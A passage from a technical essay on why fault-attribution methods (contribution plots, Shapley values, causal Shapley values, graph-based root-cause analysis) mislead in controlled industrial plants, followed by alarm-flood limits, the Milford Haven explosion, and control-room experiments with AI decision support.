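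*Contribution plots for Statistical Process Control* (Van den Kerkhof, Vanlaer and colleagues, 2013) analyses this problem and compares the ordinary and reconstruction-based contributions with a third method, partial decomposition. This method multiplies a sensor's residual by its deviation from its average, giving $x_i (Cx)_i$. The result is zero for any sensor at its average, so sensor 2 in the table would correctly get a contribution of zero. But the plant is rarely at its average. Suppose sensor 2 correctly reads 10 below its average, so that sensor 1 should read 20 below, but a fault makes sensor 1 read only 10 below. Partial decomposition then gives a contribution of 40 for the healthy sensor 2 and −20 for the faulty sensor 1, out of a total of 20.

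All three methods smear, because each contribution depends on a weighted sum of all the readings. Van den Kerkhof and colleagues showed that the weights depend on how many principal components the engineer keeps. They also showed that smearing tends to be worse between sensors that are normally correlated, yet engineers use such a model because sensors are correlated.

Their simulation had six sensors driven by three hidden variables plus noise. They fitted the models to 2,000 normal samples, then generated 3,000 faulty samples for each size of fault, in one sensor or two. For comparison, they looked for the scaled readings furthest from their averages.

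For small faults in a single sensor, reconstruction-based contributions to the SPE identified the faulty sensor most often, and partial decomposition also did better than looking at each sensor alone. For large single faults, all three reached 100%, while ordinary contributions did worse. With two faulty sensors, looking at each sensor alone was clearly the best approach overall. Partial decomposition came second, and ordinary contributions to the SPE never identified more than 7% of the double faults correctly. Keeping two or four components instead of the correct three could reduce accuracy, and in a real plant nobody knows the correct number.

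Plots therefore have an advantage in a rather narrow case, when one sensor has a small fault. The sensor's ordinary variation can hide such a fault, but it can stand out when the reading is compared with the value expected from the other sensors. Van den Kerkhof and colleagues advise using contributions only if the principal components have a clear physical meaning. Otherwise, they recommend raising the alarm with the combined score and then examining each sensor separately. *Evaluation of Diagnosis Methods in PCA-based Multivariate Statistical Process Control* (2018) also found that examining variables separately was more reliable, on both random simulated data and data from realistic sources.

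This is good advice for large or multiple faults, but some alarms go off because of an odd combination of readings that are each within their usual range. An operator who examines each sensor separately would then see nothing unusual and might dismiss a real fault.

### Neural-network detectors

Many neural-network detectors, such as autoencoders, compress the readings into a few numbers, rebuild the readings from them, and raise an alarm if the rebuilt readings differ too much from the originals. A false reading can alter the compressed numbers and so spoil the reconstruction of healthy sensors' readings. *A scalable algorithm for identifying multiple sensor faults using disentangled RNNs* (2019) changes the training of a recurrent network, which processes readings in sequence, to reduce this smearing. *ABIGX* (2023) proves that ordinary and reconstruction-based contributions are linear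 cases of a broader attribution method that also covers neural networks. It also describes a related smearing problem in models that classify faults.

Replacing contributions with Shapley values doesn't remove the problem. For the SPE, with average readings as the baseline, Shapley values are identical to partial decomposition, so they too can be larger for the healthy sensor. In *On Using the Shapley Value for Anomaly Localization*, Blum, Fang and Freytag (2025) studied a different score, based on how improbable the readings are. They simulated two sensors with a correlation of 0.8 and added a fault only to the second. As the fault grew, the probability that a threshold test on the first sensor's Shapley value would wrongly flag that sensor approached one. A test using only the first sensor's reading did not get worse.

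Smearing would affect a ranked list less than this threshold test. If the healthy sensor is at its average and the fault is large, the same formula gives the faulty sensor about 68% of the total and the healthy one 32%. Shapley values can also be the better choice. In *Statistical Analysis of using the Shapley Value for Sensor Anomaly Localization*, Fang and Blum (2026) replaced the score with mathematically optimal classifiers. They proved that, for two sensors that are correlated strongly enough, the Shapley test does better than the single-sensor test if the correlation is positive and worse if it is negative. Both papers analyse probability models, so they show that smearing can affect Shapley values but don't measure how often it does in trained networks.

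*Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (Mishra, Patil and colleagues, 2026) argues that attributions become unreliable when they ignore correlations between sensors. Its method replaces a sensor's readings with those from normal periods in which the other sensors behaved similarly. The method identified the responsible sensors more accurately on two benchmarks, but it can't resolve the two-sensor tie. Suppose sensor 1 reads 10 and sensor 2 reads 0. In the normal periods that match sensor 1, sensor 2 reads 5, and in those that match sensor 2, sensor 1 reads 0, so replacing either sensor's reading removes the whole alarm score.

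*Enabling Predictive Maintenance in District Heating Substations* (2025) uses another method, ARCANA, which looks for a small correction to a few inputs that lets an autoencoder reconstruct the readings well. The method assumes that a fault disturbs only a few inputs. In the example with the shared power supply, changing sensor 2's reading alone would restore the normal pattern, so a search for the smallest correction would pick sensor 2, the only healthy sensor.

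To measure smearing in trained detectors, researchers need faults that alter one reading without affecting the rest of the equipment. Dahiya and Gupta (2026), in *Sensor Diagnosis for Fuel and Emissions Monitoring in Heavy-Duty Diesel Vehicles*, created such faults by altering recorded measurements from a diesel engine. Given groups of 20 measurements that had raised an alarm, an autoencoder identified the faulty sensor in 85.7% of cases and principal component analysis in 91.8%. A method that tested replacements for suspect readings achieved 96.7%, but simply choosing the sensor with the largest prediction error, adjusted for the error's normal size, did slightly better at 97.4%. The autoencoder's result is weak evidence about neural networks in general, because training had not converged in 19 of its 21 runs.

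Misattribution is much more common in tests on whole plants. Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024), in *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection*, trained three kinds of neural network on data from two water plants and the simulated Tennessee Eastman process, then tested them on 156 manipulations of sensors and of actuators such as valves. At the moment of detection, the manipulated component had the largest error in only 39%, 30% and 24% of the manipulations that the three networks detected, respectively. Rankings based on SHAP or saliency maps were no better at that moment.

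Smearing is probably not the main reason for these results. Fung and colleagues also tested two detectors that model each sensor separately and so can't smear a fault across sensors. These did even worse, ranking the manipulated component first in 8% and 18% of cases. In one water-plant attack, a false chemical reading did not trigger the network's alarm by itself. The alarm came more than 100 seconds later, after the plant had responded to the false reading and other sensors had begun to record real changes.

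## Why an attribution does not identify a cause

An attribution could have shown exactly which sensors led the detector to raise that late alarm, but the changes those sensors recorded were effects of the false chemical reading. An operator who assumed the top-ranked sensor was the root cause would have started investigating in the wrong place.

A faithful attribution shows the operator which inputs moved the model's score. It does not show what event moved those inputs or what would happen if the operator changed one of them. The event happened in the plant, possibly where there is no sensor, and the effect of a change depends on how the plant responds, about which the model may contain no information. It is easy to confuse an input's effect on the score with its effect on the plant, as the pulp-mill operators did when they assumed that an important input must cause the outcome.

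*Causality in Explainable AI*, an article from CHAI, a British research hub on causality in healthcare, describes an image classifier that correctly reported a brain tumour. An explanation tool showed that the classifier had relied on the eyeball in the scan. The eyeball caused the classification, but nobody would conclude that it had caused the tumour. Confusing the cause of a model's output with the cause of the problem it reports is harder to notice in a control room, because a valve at an unusual 70% is a believable reason for a cooling problem.

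### The cooling loop as three equations

Let $W$, $V$ and $T$ be the deviations of the inlet-water temperature, the valve opening and the reactor temperature from normal. Choose the units so that one unit of extra valve opening cancels one unit of warming:

$$T = W - V.$$

The controller adjusts the valve until the reactor returns to its normal temperature, so the valve settles at $V = W$. No sensor measures $W$. The monitoring model computes the score $V + T$, and the baseline is 0 for both readings.

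When the inlet water warms by $W = 1$, the valve settles at $V = 1$ and the reactor at $T = 0$, and the score is 1. Revealing the valve's position adds 1 to the score whether it is revealed before or after the temperature, and revealing the temperature adds nothing, so the valve's Shapley value is 1 and the temperature's is 0. These values describe the model correctly.

Suppose the operator decides that the valve is the problem and returns it to its normal position. With $V = 0$, the reactor temperature rises to $T = 1$. The score is still $0 + 1 = 1$, but the attribution now assigns all of it to the temperature. The score is always $V + (W - V) = W$, regardless of the valve position, so the model accurately measures the temperature of water that it has no sensor on. The alarm is correct, but the action that the attribution seems to suggest heats the reactor.

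Bilodeau and colleagues recommend rerunning the model with changed inputs to answer questions about the score, but changing the valve reading this way doesn't show what would happen if someone moved the valve. The software would feed in $V = 0$ and leave the temperature at 0, giving a score of 0. Past records are also misleading, because whenever the valve was at its normal position, the water and the reactor were both at their normal temperatures. Causal analysis uses the word *do* to mark an intervention, which means setting a variable by hand. Observing $V = 0$ goes with $T = 0$, but $do(V = 0)$ on this particular afternoon produces $T = 1$.

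A real controller also takes time. Suppose that every minute it opens the valve further by half of the reactor's current deviation.

| Minutes after the water warms | Valve $V$ | Reactor temperature $T$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 1 |

Because the score is a sum, the columns for $V$ and $T$ are also the Shapley values. The share of the score attributed to temperature falls from all of it at the start to an eighth three minutes later, while the water and the score stay the same. The order of events is no better a guide to the root cause, since the reactor temperature changed first and nothing is wrong with the reactor.

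### How a controller hides causes in the data

Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, simulated a loop with the same structure, in which a disturbance and the controller's output add up to the controlled variable. The disturbance varied randomly for 1,000 seconds, and the controller reacted much faster than the disturbance changed. The correlation between the output and the disturbance was −0.999, even though the only causal path between them ran through the controlled variable. The controlled variable had correlations of 0.002 with the output and 0.043 with the disturbance, neither distinguishable from zero.

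In the cooling loop, the valve position would follow the water temperature almost perfectly, while the reactor temperature, which connects the two, would look unrelated to both. A model trained on such data is likely to rely on the valve position.

*Feedback, condensation and induced confounding* (Desai, Parimi and Singh, 2026) proves a general version for controllers with integral action, which keep adjusting as long as any error remains. Once such a loop has settled, the reading it regulates equals its target and carries no information about the disturbance. The proof requires, among other things, that the controller has not reached its limit. When the cooling valve is fully open, the reactor temperature starts to follow the water again, so the attribution would shift from the valve to the reactor just as the situation became dangerous.

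Simpler controllers open the valve in proportion to the temperature error. With $V = 4T$, the loop settles at $T = W/5$ and $V = 4W/5$, and the attribution is 80% valve and 20% temperature. If an engineer retunes the controller to $V = 9T$, the attribution for the same warm water becomes 90% valve and 10% temperature.

Closed-loop records can even make an effect appear to go in the wrong direction. Under the rule $V = 4T$, the valve opens further when the reactor is hotter, so an engineer who fits a line to the records will find that each unit of valve opening goes with an extra quarter of a unit of reactor temperature. Opening the valve seems to heat the reactor, although each unit of opening by hand would cool it by one unit. Desai and colleagues show that least squares, the standard way of fitting such a line, can produce this error on data from a working control loop.

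An engineer can recover the valve's true effect on the reactor by using an instrument, which is something that moves the valve and affects the reactor in no other way. Small random nudges added to the controller's command are one example. In the proportional loop, a nudge of one unit ends up opening the valve by a fifth of a unit and cooling the reactor by a fifth of a unit. The ratio of the temperature change to the valve change is −1, which is the correct effect. A plant may rarely permit such tests, but they provide evidence about interventions that attribution cannot.

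### Common causes and delayed effects

Feedback is one of several ways an input can matter to the model without causing the problem. The input and the problem can also share a cause. On a hot afternoon, warm air heats the plant's cooling water and also speeds up the fan in an electronics cabinet. A model trained mostly on summer alarms might learn to use the fan speed, and "cabinet fan 60%" would then be a faithful attribution, even though slowing the fan would not help the reactor.

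The common cause can also be hidden inside a piece of equipment. Desai and colleagues describe a power converter with a voltage meter and a current meter at its terminals. The converter's internal control loops affect both voltage and current, so anyone who sees only the meter readings finds the two moving together with no visible cause.

A disturbance can also grow as it travels, so the component that deviates most may not be the source. Pham (2026), in *Graph-Free Root Cause Analysis*, points out that methods which work without a causal graph typically take the component with the highest anomaly score for the root cause, and so go wrong in these cases. Pham's method uses both internal measurements, such as resource use, and external ones, such as response time, from each component of a cloud computing system. A component affected only by a fault elsewhere should deviate only in the external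 measurements. On 735 failures, the method ranked the right component first 68% of the time, averaged over 11 types of fault. This was a relative improvement of 21% over the best of twelve other methods.

The idea might carry over to a pump, where motor current is an internal measurement and flow is an external one. It would probably work less well for a controlled valve. The valve's position is clearly an internal measurement, but in the cooling loop it is abnormal because the valve is working correctly.

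### Two faults in the Tennessee Eastman process

The study by Gravanis and colleagues provides an example from a realistic plant. Fault 11, their cooling-water fault, is a random variation in an inlet temperature that the network does not receive. Fault 8 is a random variation in the composition of one of the feeds. The network recognised both faults equally well. The scores are averages over the first 100 samples after each disturbance began. The researchers normalised them to compare the two methods, so they are not shares of the output.

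| Variable | Fault 11, SHAP | Fault 11, Integrated Gradients | Fault 8, SHAP | Fault 8, Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor temperature | 5.74 | 4.34 | 0.93 | −0.39 |
| Reactor cooling-water valve | 4.00 | 5.01 | 0.85 | 1.62 |
| Reactor cooling-water outlet temperature | 0.65 | 2.11 | 1.60 | 6.37 |
| Compressor work | −0.08 | −0.15 | 5.04 | −0.18 |
| Separator cooling-water outlet temperature | 0.35 | 0.23 | 2.28 | −0.24 |

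In symbols, Integrated Gradients adds up the slope of the model's output $F$ between a baseline $x'$ and the readings $x$:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + a(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,da.$$

For the cooling-loop score $V + T$, the slope is 1 everywhere, so the valve gets $V$ and the temperature gets $T$, as with Shapley values, and neither method identifies the water as the cause. Their broad agreement on fault 11 is therefore good evidence about the network but hardly any evidence about the cause. The water temperature kept changing, so the controller could never quite catch up, which may explain the high score for reactor temperature.

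For fault 8, SHAP ranked compressor work and the separator's cooling-water outlet temperature highest, while Integrated Gradients ranked the outlet temperature and valve of the reactor's cooling system highest. None of these variables measures composition. The network also received six measurements of the reactor feed's composition, but none scored above 0.43 with either method, possibly because the analyser reports only every six minutes, with a further six-minute delay. Faster sensors may already have given the network the information it needed by then. Both methods ranked other variables above the sensors that an engineer looking for a change in the feed would want to see first.

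Gravanis and colleagues argue that attributions still help to identify the subsystem where the fault occurred. They grouped the faults by the part of the plant affected, and the same three variables stood out for faults that act on the reactor: its temperature, cooling-water valve and cooling-water outlet temperature. When the supply of one reactant failed, both methods pointed to the valve that controls that reactant. Such a hint would help an operator who has more than 50 variables to check.

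However, the faults that act directly on the reactor include warm inlet water, a sticking cooling valve and a change in heat transfer inside the reactor, and each needs a different repair. Gravanis and colleagues also note that the plant's control system responds to most disturbances through the reactor, so the reactor's variables can stand out even when the fault began elsewhere. Integrated Gradients' list for fault 8 appears to be an example. In their experiment the network also outputs a fault label, which, if correct, would be more informative to the operator than the subsystem alone. Knowing the subsystem would be most useful for a fault the network had never learned, but they did not test this.

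The argument for preferring SHAP's answer for fault 8 is that its variables deviated further from normal. Deviations should be larger close to the root cause, while the control system absorbs those further away. That may often be true, but in the cooling loop the controller absorbs the deviation nearest to the disturbance, in the reactor temperature, and leaves a large one in the valve.

*An Explainable GNN Framework for Component-Level Anomaly Diagnosis* (2026) ranks relationships between variables instead of single variables. In one Tennessee Eastman fault, the ratio of two components in a feed changes, and the controller adjusts the flow of another feed to compensate. Earlier work had often named that flow as a root-cause variable, and the paper warns against reading its own result that way. For the sticking cooling valve, the top-ranked relationship was between cooling-water flow and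 reactor temperature, which is a good description of the fault. But warmer inlet water would disturb the same relationship, because the same flow would cool the reactor less.

### Shapley values that use a causal diagram

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, proposed an attribution in which setting one input lets the others respond as they would in the world. They kept the Shapley formula and changed the function $v$ to

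$$v(S) = E\bigl[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\bigr],$$

the expected output if someone set the inputs in $S$ to their actual values by hand. This differs from both the independent and the conditional version, because it requires knowledge of which variables influence which.

Heskes and colleagues illustrate how an attribution can miss a cause, using a model that predicts bicycle rentals in Washington. On 10 October and 3 December 2012 the temperature was about 13 °C, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. Independent Shapley values gave similar explanations for both days, attributing the predictions mainly to temperature. Causal Shapley values also attributed part of each prediction to the season, because it influences temperature, and so distinguished a cool day for October from a mild one for December.

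The cooling loop is a harder test. The table shows how the causal Shapley values for the alarm with $W = 1$, $V = 1$ and $T = 0$ depend on what the engineer can supply.

| What the engineer supplies | Inlet water | Valve | Reactor temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| An inlet thermometer and the correct diagram | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| The correct diagram, but no inlet thermometer | no share | 1/2 | 1/2 |
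| A diagram without the inlet water | no share | 1 | 0 |

With an inlet thermometer, setting the water to $W = 1$ makes the controller open the valve, and the score rises to 1. The water therefore gets full credit in every order except the two in which it comes last. Heskes and colleagues also discuss a variant that considers only orders in which causes come before their effects, which would give the water all the credit. The monitoring model never reads the inlet thermometer, so no ordinary attribution that is true to the model could produce this result.

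Without the thermometer, the calculation can only set the valve and the reactor temperature. Opening the valve by hand while the water is at its usual temperature would cool the reactor to $T = -1$ and leave the score at 0. Setting only the reactor temperature to normal also leaves the score at 0, while setting both raises it to 1, so each gets half. The reactor temperature gets a share even though it is normal, because a normal temperature is unusual when the valve is wide open. The two shares have to add up to the full score, which leaves no share for a cause without a sensor.

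In the third row, the most worrying one, the engineer has forgotten the inlet water and drawn a single arrow from the valve to the reactor. The software estimates that the valve has no effect on the reactor, because in the records the reactor stayed at its normal temperature whatever the valve's position. The resulting attribution still assigns everything to the valve, as the original did, but it is now presented as the output of a causal method.

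Heskes and colleagues acknowledge that a complete causal model is hardly realistic, and that even with one, some effects can't be calculated from observed data. Their method needs only a rough causal order and, for variables that share a position in that order, whether a common cause or mutual influence links them. Control engineers can often provide this information because the control loops were designed. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) simplifies a related calculation by estimating all the necessary effects from one causal model. Neither method can detect a cause missing from the causal structure it is given.

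### Searching for the root cause on a graph

Other methods look for where the disturbance entered instead of explaining the score. Most need a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) notes that an influential line of this work assumes a known causal model. It also notes that Granger causality, a popular substitute, measures whether one signal's past helps predict another, not the effect of interventions.

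Engineers can try to learn the graph from data, but Kennaway's simulation suggests why this is difficult in a controlled plant. Many learning algorithms assume that causally connected variables are correlated, an assumption called faithfulness (unrelated to the faithfulness of explanations). A good controller violates this assumption by design. *Graph Autoencoder for Process Monitoring* (2026) reports that neither correlation nor transfer entropy, a measure of how well one signal predicts another, recovered the known causal structure of the Tennessee Eastman process. The paper's own algorithm did produce a graph consistent with the plant's mechanisms.

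dos Santos, Rocha and Krohling (2025), in *Combining SHAP and Causal Analysis for Interpretable Fault Detection in Industrial Processes*, used SHAP to choose 10 of the Tennessee Eastman variables and then ran five graph-learning algorithms on them. They stress that cooling and stripper variables were central in all five graphs. But SHAP had supplied the same ten variables to every algorithm, so some agreement was inevitable, and the graphs disagree about where trouble starts. One has the flow out of the stripper at its root and another the reactor's cooling-water flow. In a third, the strongest direct influence on faults comes from the stripper's temperature. The graphs also treat faults as a single outcome, although the standard faults begin in different parts of the plant. The inlet temperature of the cooling water could not appear in any of them.

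*Root Cause Analysis of Outliers in Unknown Cyclic Graphs* (Schkoda and Janzing, 2025) presents a more careful method. It does not require a known causal graph, allows feedback and works from a single abnormal sample. It assumes that influences are linear and that the fault adds a large disturbance to one or a few variables while the plant's normal relationships continue to hold.

The method multiplies the abnormal readings by the inverse of the covariance matrix from normal running. Suppose $X_1$ influences $X_2$, both have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. A shift of 10 in $X_1$ gives readings of about 10 and 8, both clearly abnormal. The multiplication turns these into 10 and 0, so only the root cause stands out. A shift of 10 in $X_2$ gives readings of 0 and 10, which become −22 and 28. Both now stand out, but the method rules out $X_1$ because its original reading was normal.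 Schkoda and Janzing prove that, barring coincidental cancellations, only the root cause and any direct influences on it that lie on a loop with it remain.

In the cooling loop with a proportional controller, these steps leave both sensors on the list. The water affects the reactor temperature, and the valve both affects the temperature directly and responds to it. Schkoda and Janzing say that no method can identify a root cause that nobody measured. At best, a method can find the earliest measured variables that the cause affected, which here means the reactor temperature. If the controller is so good that the temperature looks normal, the last step would remove the temperature from the list and leave only the valve.

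One can also use a coarser graph. *Data Driven Diagnosis for Large Cyber-Physical-Systems with Minimal Prior Information* (2025) uses a graph of subsystems instead of single sensors and assumes that engineers can provide it. Engineers are more likely to get such a graph right, and "the cooling system" is a correct answer when the inlet water is warm, even without an inlet sensor. The diagnosis would still go wrong if the graph left out a connection, such as a cooling tower that two reactors share.

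### Diagnosis from physical laws

Where engineers know the physics, they can write down the relationships instead of having a model learn them from data. In *Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems*, the language-model explainer relies on a diagnostic tool, PRO-AID, that works this way. The tool contains equations for the conservation of mass, momentum and energy that a healthy plant must satisfy. When the two sides of an equation differ by more than noise can explain, at least one sensor or component involved in that equation must be faulty. Each known fault violates a particular set of equations, and the tool looks for the fault whose set matches the equations that failed.

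In a demonstration on a liquid-sodium loop at Argonne National Laboratory, operators added 10 °C to the output of one thermocouple on a heat exchanger. About a minute later, five of the diagnostic tool's equations no longer balanced. All five used that thermocouple, and the pattern matched only one fault on its list of possible faults. An operator can follow this reasoning from the fault to its symptoms and back, which an attribution does not allow.

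PRO-AID can also calculate some quantities that have no sensor. In the cooling loop, it can find the unmeasured cause, the temperature of the water entering the loop, from the same heat balance that predicts the outlet temperature. If the reaction gives off the same heat as usual and the flow is proportional to the valve opening, the water warms by about 9 degrees when the valve is 70% open, so an outlet reading of 37 °C means that the water entered at about 28 °C.

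The answer depends on the model of the plant being right. If a blockage in the pipe lets through only half the water that the valve opening implies, the flow is equivalent to a normal opening of 35%. Water that enters at an ordinary 20 °C then warms by about 17 degrees and leaves at 37 °C. These readings are the same as those caused by warm inlet water, so the software would wrongly report warm inlet water. A flow meter or a measurement at the inlet pipe could distinguish the two cases. The sodium test does not show how PRO-AID would handle such a blockage, because the injected fault was on its list and every equation was appropriate.

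### Explanations that remove suspected causes

In a simulator, one can test a suspected cause more directly by removing it and seeing whether the failure still occurs. Two papers develop this idea using actual causality, a theory about the causes of particular past events. In *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) explain the crashes of a simulated self-driving car by finding a smallest set of obstacles that still produces the same crash when the others are removed. In *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026) also search for a smallest set whose removal prevents the crash.

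A set of factors that is enough to reproduce a failure can be quite different from a set whose removal prevents it. In one crash, obstacles 3, 5 and 6 were enough to cause the collision. Removing obstacle 3 did not prevent it, because obstacles 1, 5 and 6 were also enough, but removing 1 and 3 together prevented it. An engineer studying a failure needs the first kind of set, while an operator trying to end one needs the second. An operator given the first kind could fix something that makes no difference on its own.

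Both papers assume that any obstacle can be removed without moving the others. This holds on a race track but not in a cooling loop, where the valve position and temperatures are linked. If an engineer applied the method to the monitoring model and reset the valve and temperature readings independently, resetting the valve alone would end the alarm, repeating the attribution's mistake. If the engineer instead applied it to a simulator of the plant, holding the valve at its normal position would heat the reactor and leave the score at 1, while returning the inlet water to normal would bring everything back to 0, so the method would correctly identify the water as the cause.

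This works only if the inlet temperature is on the list of things to remove. Elimelech and colleagues keep conditions such as the shape of the track fixed and treat them as an implicit part of every explanation, and an engineer could easily do the same with the cooling-water supply. The simulator also has to reproduce that afternoon, which requires a temperature that nobody measured. If it runs with water at the ordinary temperature, no alarm occurs and the method has no failure to explain, though an alert engineer would learn something from the mismatch.

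The searches take many simulation runs. Elimelech and colleagues needed a median of 1,152 runs to try every combination for crashes with 15 obstacles. A better-ordered search cut the median to 399 without making the explanations larger. Yaacov and colleagues used 400 runs to find a similar scene in which the car did not crash, which took at least seven minutes on average in every setting they tried. By comparison, the valve in the cooling-loop example had half an hour left before it was fully open.

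## Too much explanation during an abnormal event

Operators need time to read an explanation, even when software produces it instantly. During an abnormal event, an explanation that is faithful, useful and right about the cause can still take up time that the operator needs to attend to the plant.

### Workload, situation awareness and alarm floods

Workload is the mental demand a task places on a person. Researchers often measure it with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on which people rate the mental, physical and time demands of a task, their effort, their frustration and their own performance. They can also infer it from performance, heart rate or brain activity. Lower workload is not always better, since people do worse when events come very rarely as well as when they come too fast, as Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2025) note in *Explainable artificial intelligence in air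 traffic control*.

Situation awareness is knowing what the plant is doing, what that means and what is likely to happen next. An operator can have a low workload and poor awareness at once, for instance by pressing whatever button the screen recommends. In SART, a common measure, people rate their own awareness after a task. In SPAM, another measure, they answer questions during the task. People who have lost track of a situation may not realise it, so their self-ratings may miss the problem.

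The main alarm-management standards, the American ANSI/ISA-18.2 and the international IEC 62682, define an alarm flood as more than ten alarms in ten minutes for one operator. A flood is commonly considered over when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. The standards describe a long-run average of one alarm every ten minutes as likely to be acceptable and two as about the most an operator can manage.

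### The Milford Haven explosion

An accident at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994 strongly influenced these limits. A thunderstorm had disrupted the whole refinery that morning, and the staff had shut down every unit except one. According to *Explosion et incendies Raffinerie Texaco*, a Belgian government note by Direction risques chimiques, a low-level alarm in that unit led to several valves closing. When the level recovered, one valve stayed shut, although the control room display showed it as open. Liquid built up in the vessels for several hours.

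The operators eventually realised that something was wrong and tried to vent the excess to the flare, where a refinery burns off surplus gas. Process Engineering's *Luck helped mitigate Texaco fire* reports that this overloaded the flare system. A corroded pipe failed, and about 20 tonnes of liquid and vapour escaped. The explosion injured 26 people, and rebuilding cost about £48 million.

HSE's 1997 investigation report found that the two operators faced 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, an average of one every 2.4 seconds. Even if they had split the alarms equally, each would have had about 125 in ten minutes, more than twelve times today's threshold for an alarm flood.

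HSE's shorter case summary, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, lists causes including too many alarms, screens that gave no overview of the process, poor maintenance and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. An operator could have worked out that the valve was shut by comparing the flows into and out of the vessels, but no screen made that comparison easy. The incident summary from the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) concludes that a plant should have no more alarms than its operator can effectively monitor.

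The Milford Haven alarms came without explanations. If each alarm in the last 11 minutes had included one that took 15 seconds to read, the operators would have needed almost 69 minutes to read them all.

### A budget of 600 seconds

A much milder flood is enough to use up all of an operator's time. If 40 alarms arrive in ten minutes, each with an explanation that takes 15 seconds to read, reading them all takes the whole ten minutes. At an ordinary reading speed of about 240 words a minute, each explanation is only 60 words long. Klymenko's telemetry system allows up to 80 words, which would take 20 seconds to read.

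The average also doesn't show how unevenly alarms arrive. If 30 of the 40 come in the first two minutes, an operator who reads them in order will have finished eight by then. The operator will not start on the thirtieth, which might be the one that identifies the cause, until more than seven minutes into the event.

Few operators would try to read every explanation. Most would skip some, and they would have to choose which ones before knowing what they contain. Even at the threshold of an alarm flood, reading ten explanations of this length takes a quarter of the available time.

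The arithmetic also leaves out how reading interferes with diagnosis. To diagnose the cooling loop, the operator has to keep in mind that the reactor is at 82 °C and rising, the valve is at 70%, and the outlet temperature has barely moved. Reading about another alarm takes their eyes off the trend and uses much of the same working memory. When they return to the trend, the reactor may be at 83 °C, and they have to find their place again. Cartocci and colleagues chose a picture over text because, they argued, text can monopolise attention when events move fast.

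Explanations also tend to be longest during large upsets, when operators have the least time to read them. Suppose the software lists as many sensors as it needs to account for 80% of an alarm score. For the warm cooling water, it lists two, with shares of 56% and 44%. In an upset that disturbs 20 sensors equally, each has a share of 5%, so it lists 16. A language-model explainer likewise has more facts to include. Operators can take in the text of a weekly nuisance alarm at a glance, but a rare combination of faults produces sentences that nobody on the shift has seen before. This argument is based on how explanations are built; the control-room experiments did not vary the length of an explanation during an alarm flood.

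### AI advice in a simulated control room

The closest experiment used a simulated formaldehyde plant with 80 alarms, some of them irrelevant. In *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024) divided 48 volunteers, mostly students, into two groups. One group of 23 had on-screen procedures for each alarm, and the other 25 also had an AI suggestion box. The box named the detected fault and its possible consequences, recommended actions, and gave an exact value for any control the operator had to set by hand.

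Each participant handled three faults. In the first, the automatic pressure control in a methanol tank failed. In the second, the tank's nitrogen supply failed, and the backup took two minutes to start. In the third, a cooling fault could not be repaired from the control room, so the participant had to call a supervisor and keep the reactor from overheating while a field operator dealt with the fault. The table gives average times in seconds. Reaction is the first switch to manual control, and response is the corrective adjustment.

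| Fault | Reaction, no AI | Reaction, with AI | Response, no AI | Response, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank pressure control | 276 | 107 | 339 | 259 |
| Nitrogen supply | 267 | 63 | 361 | 155 |
| Cooling, reactor at risk | 190 | 117 | 788 | 680 |

The gains in reaction time were statistically significant for the first two faults, but the gain in response time was significant only for the second. For the third and hardest fault, neither gain was significant, nor was the difference in overall performance.

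Overall workload did not differ significantly between the groups. Of the six ratings that make up the workload index, only frustration was clearly lower with the AI. Mietkiewicz and colleagues still conclude that the system reduced workload, citing frustration and a lower heart rate, but the heart-rate difference was borderline, so it is fairer to say that the task was less frustrating with the AI.

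People with the AI scored significantly lower on the situation awareness questions asked during the task, especially those about monitoring and intervention. Their ratings of their own awareness afterwards did not differ from the other group's, so they apparently did not notice. Mietkiewicz and colleagues suspect that people relied too much on the system, and suggest that working through a procedure, although slower, teaches people more about the situation.

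A second analysis of the experiment, *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024), complicates this account. It found that people who rated the AI as easier to understand tended to have better awareness. A clearer explanation might protect awareness, or people who were following events well might also have found the explanation clearer. Abbas and colleagues do not list this correlation among those that survived a correction for multiple tests.

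Their most relevant finding is that the AI group's control settings became less accurate and its reported workload rose after a second critical alarm, when alarms began to pile up. This was probably because the reactor needed constant adjustment, so the recommended value kept changing. Each change made an acknowledgement button blink and gave participants more to read and another value to enter. These comparisons come from charts without significance tests, and the overload coincided with the hardest fault, so they cannot show how much of the decline was due to the number of alarms.

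The wider experiment had 92 participants and also included two groups with paper procedures. In *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) report that several people did not immediately notice the AI's suggestion. Others tried to follow the suggestion and the on-screen procedure together, thought that the two conflicted, and stopped using the AI. During the third fault, the supervisor told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm alone, but none did. If people cannot ignore other alarms even when told to, a designer should not count on them to ignore other explanations.

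Some participants turned to the AI only when they saw they had no time to go through the procedure. That seems a sensible way to use a short recommendation, but it meant they were using an unfamiliar display at the busiest moment.

All these results compare people who had AI advice with people who had none. The advice included a diagnosis, an action and a number, so the experiment can't separate the effect of explaining the fault from the effect of telling people what to do about it.

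### Explanations that lowered workload

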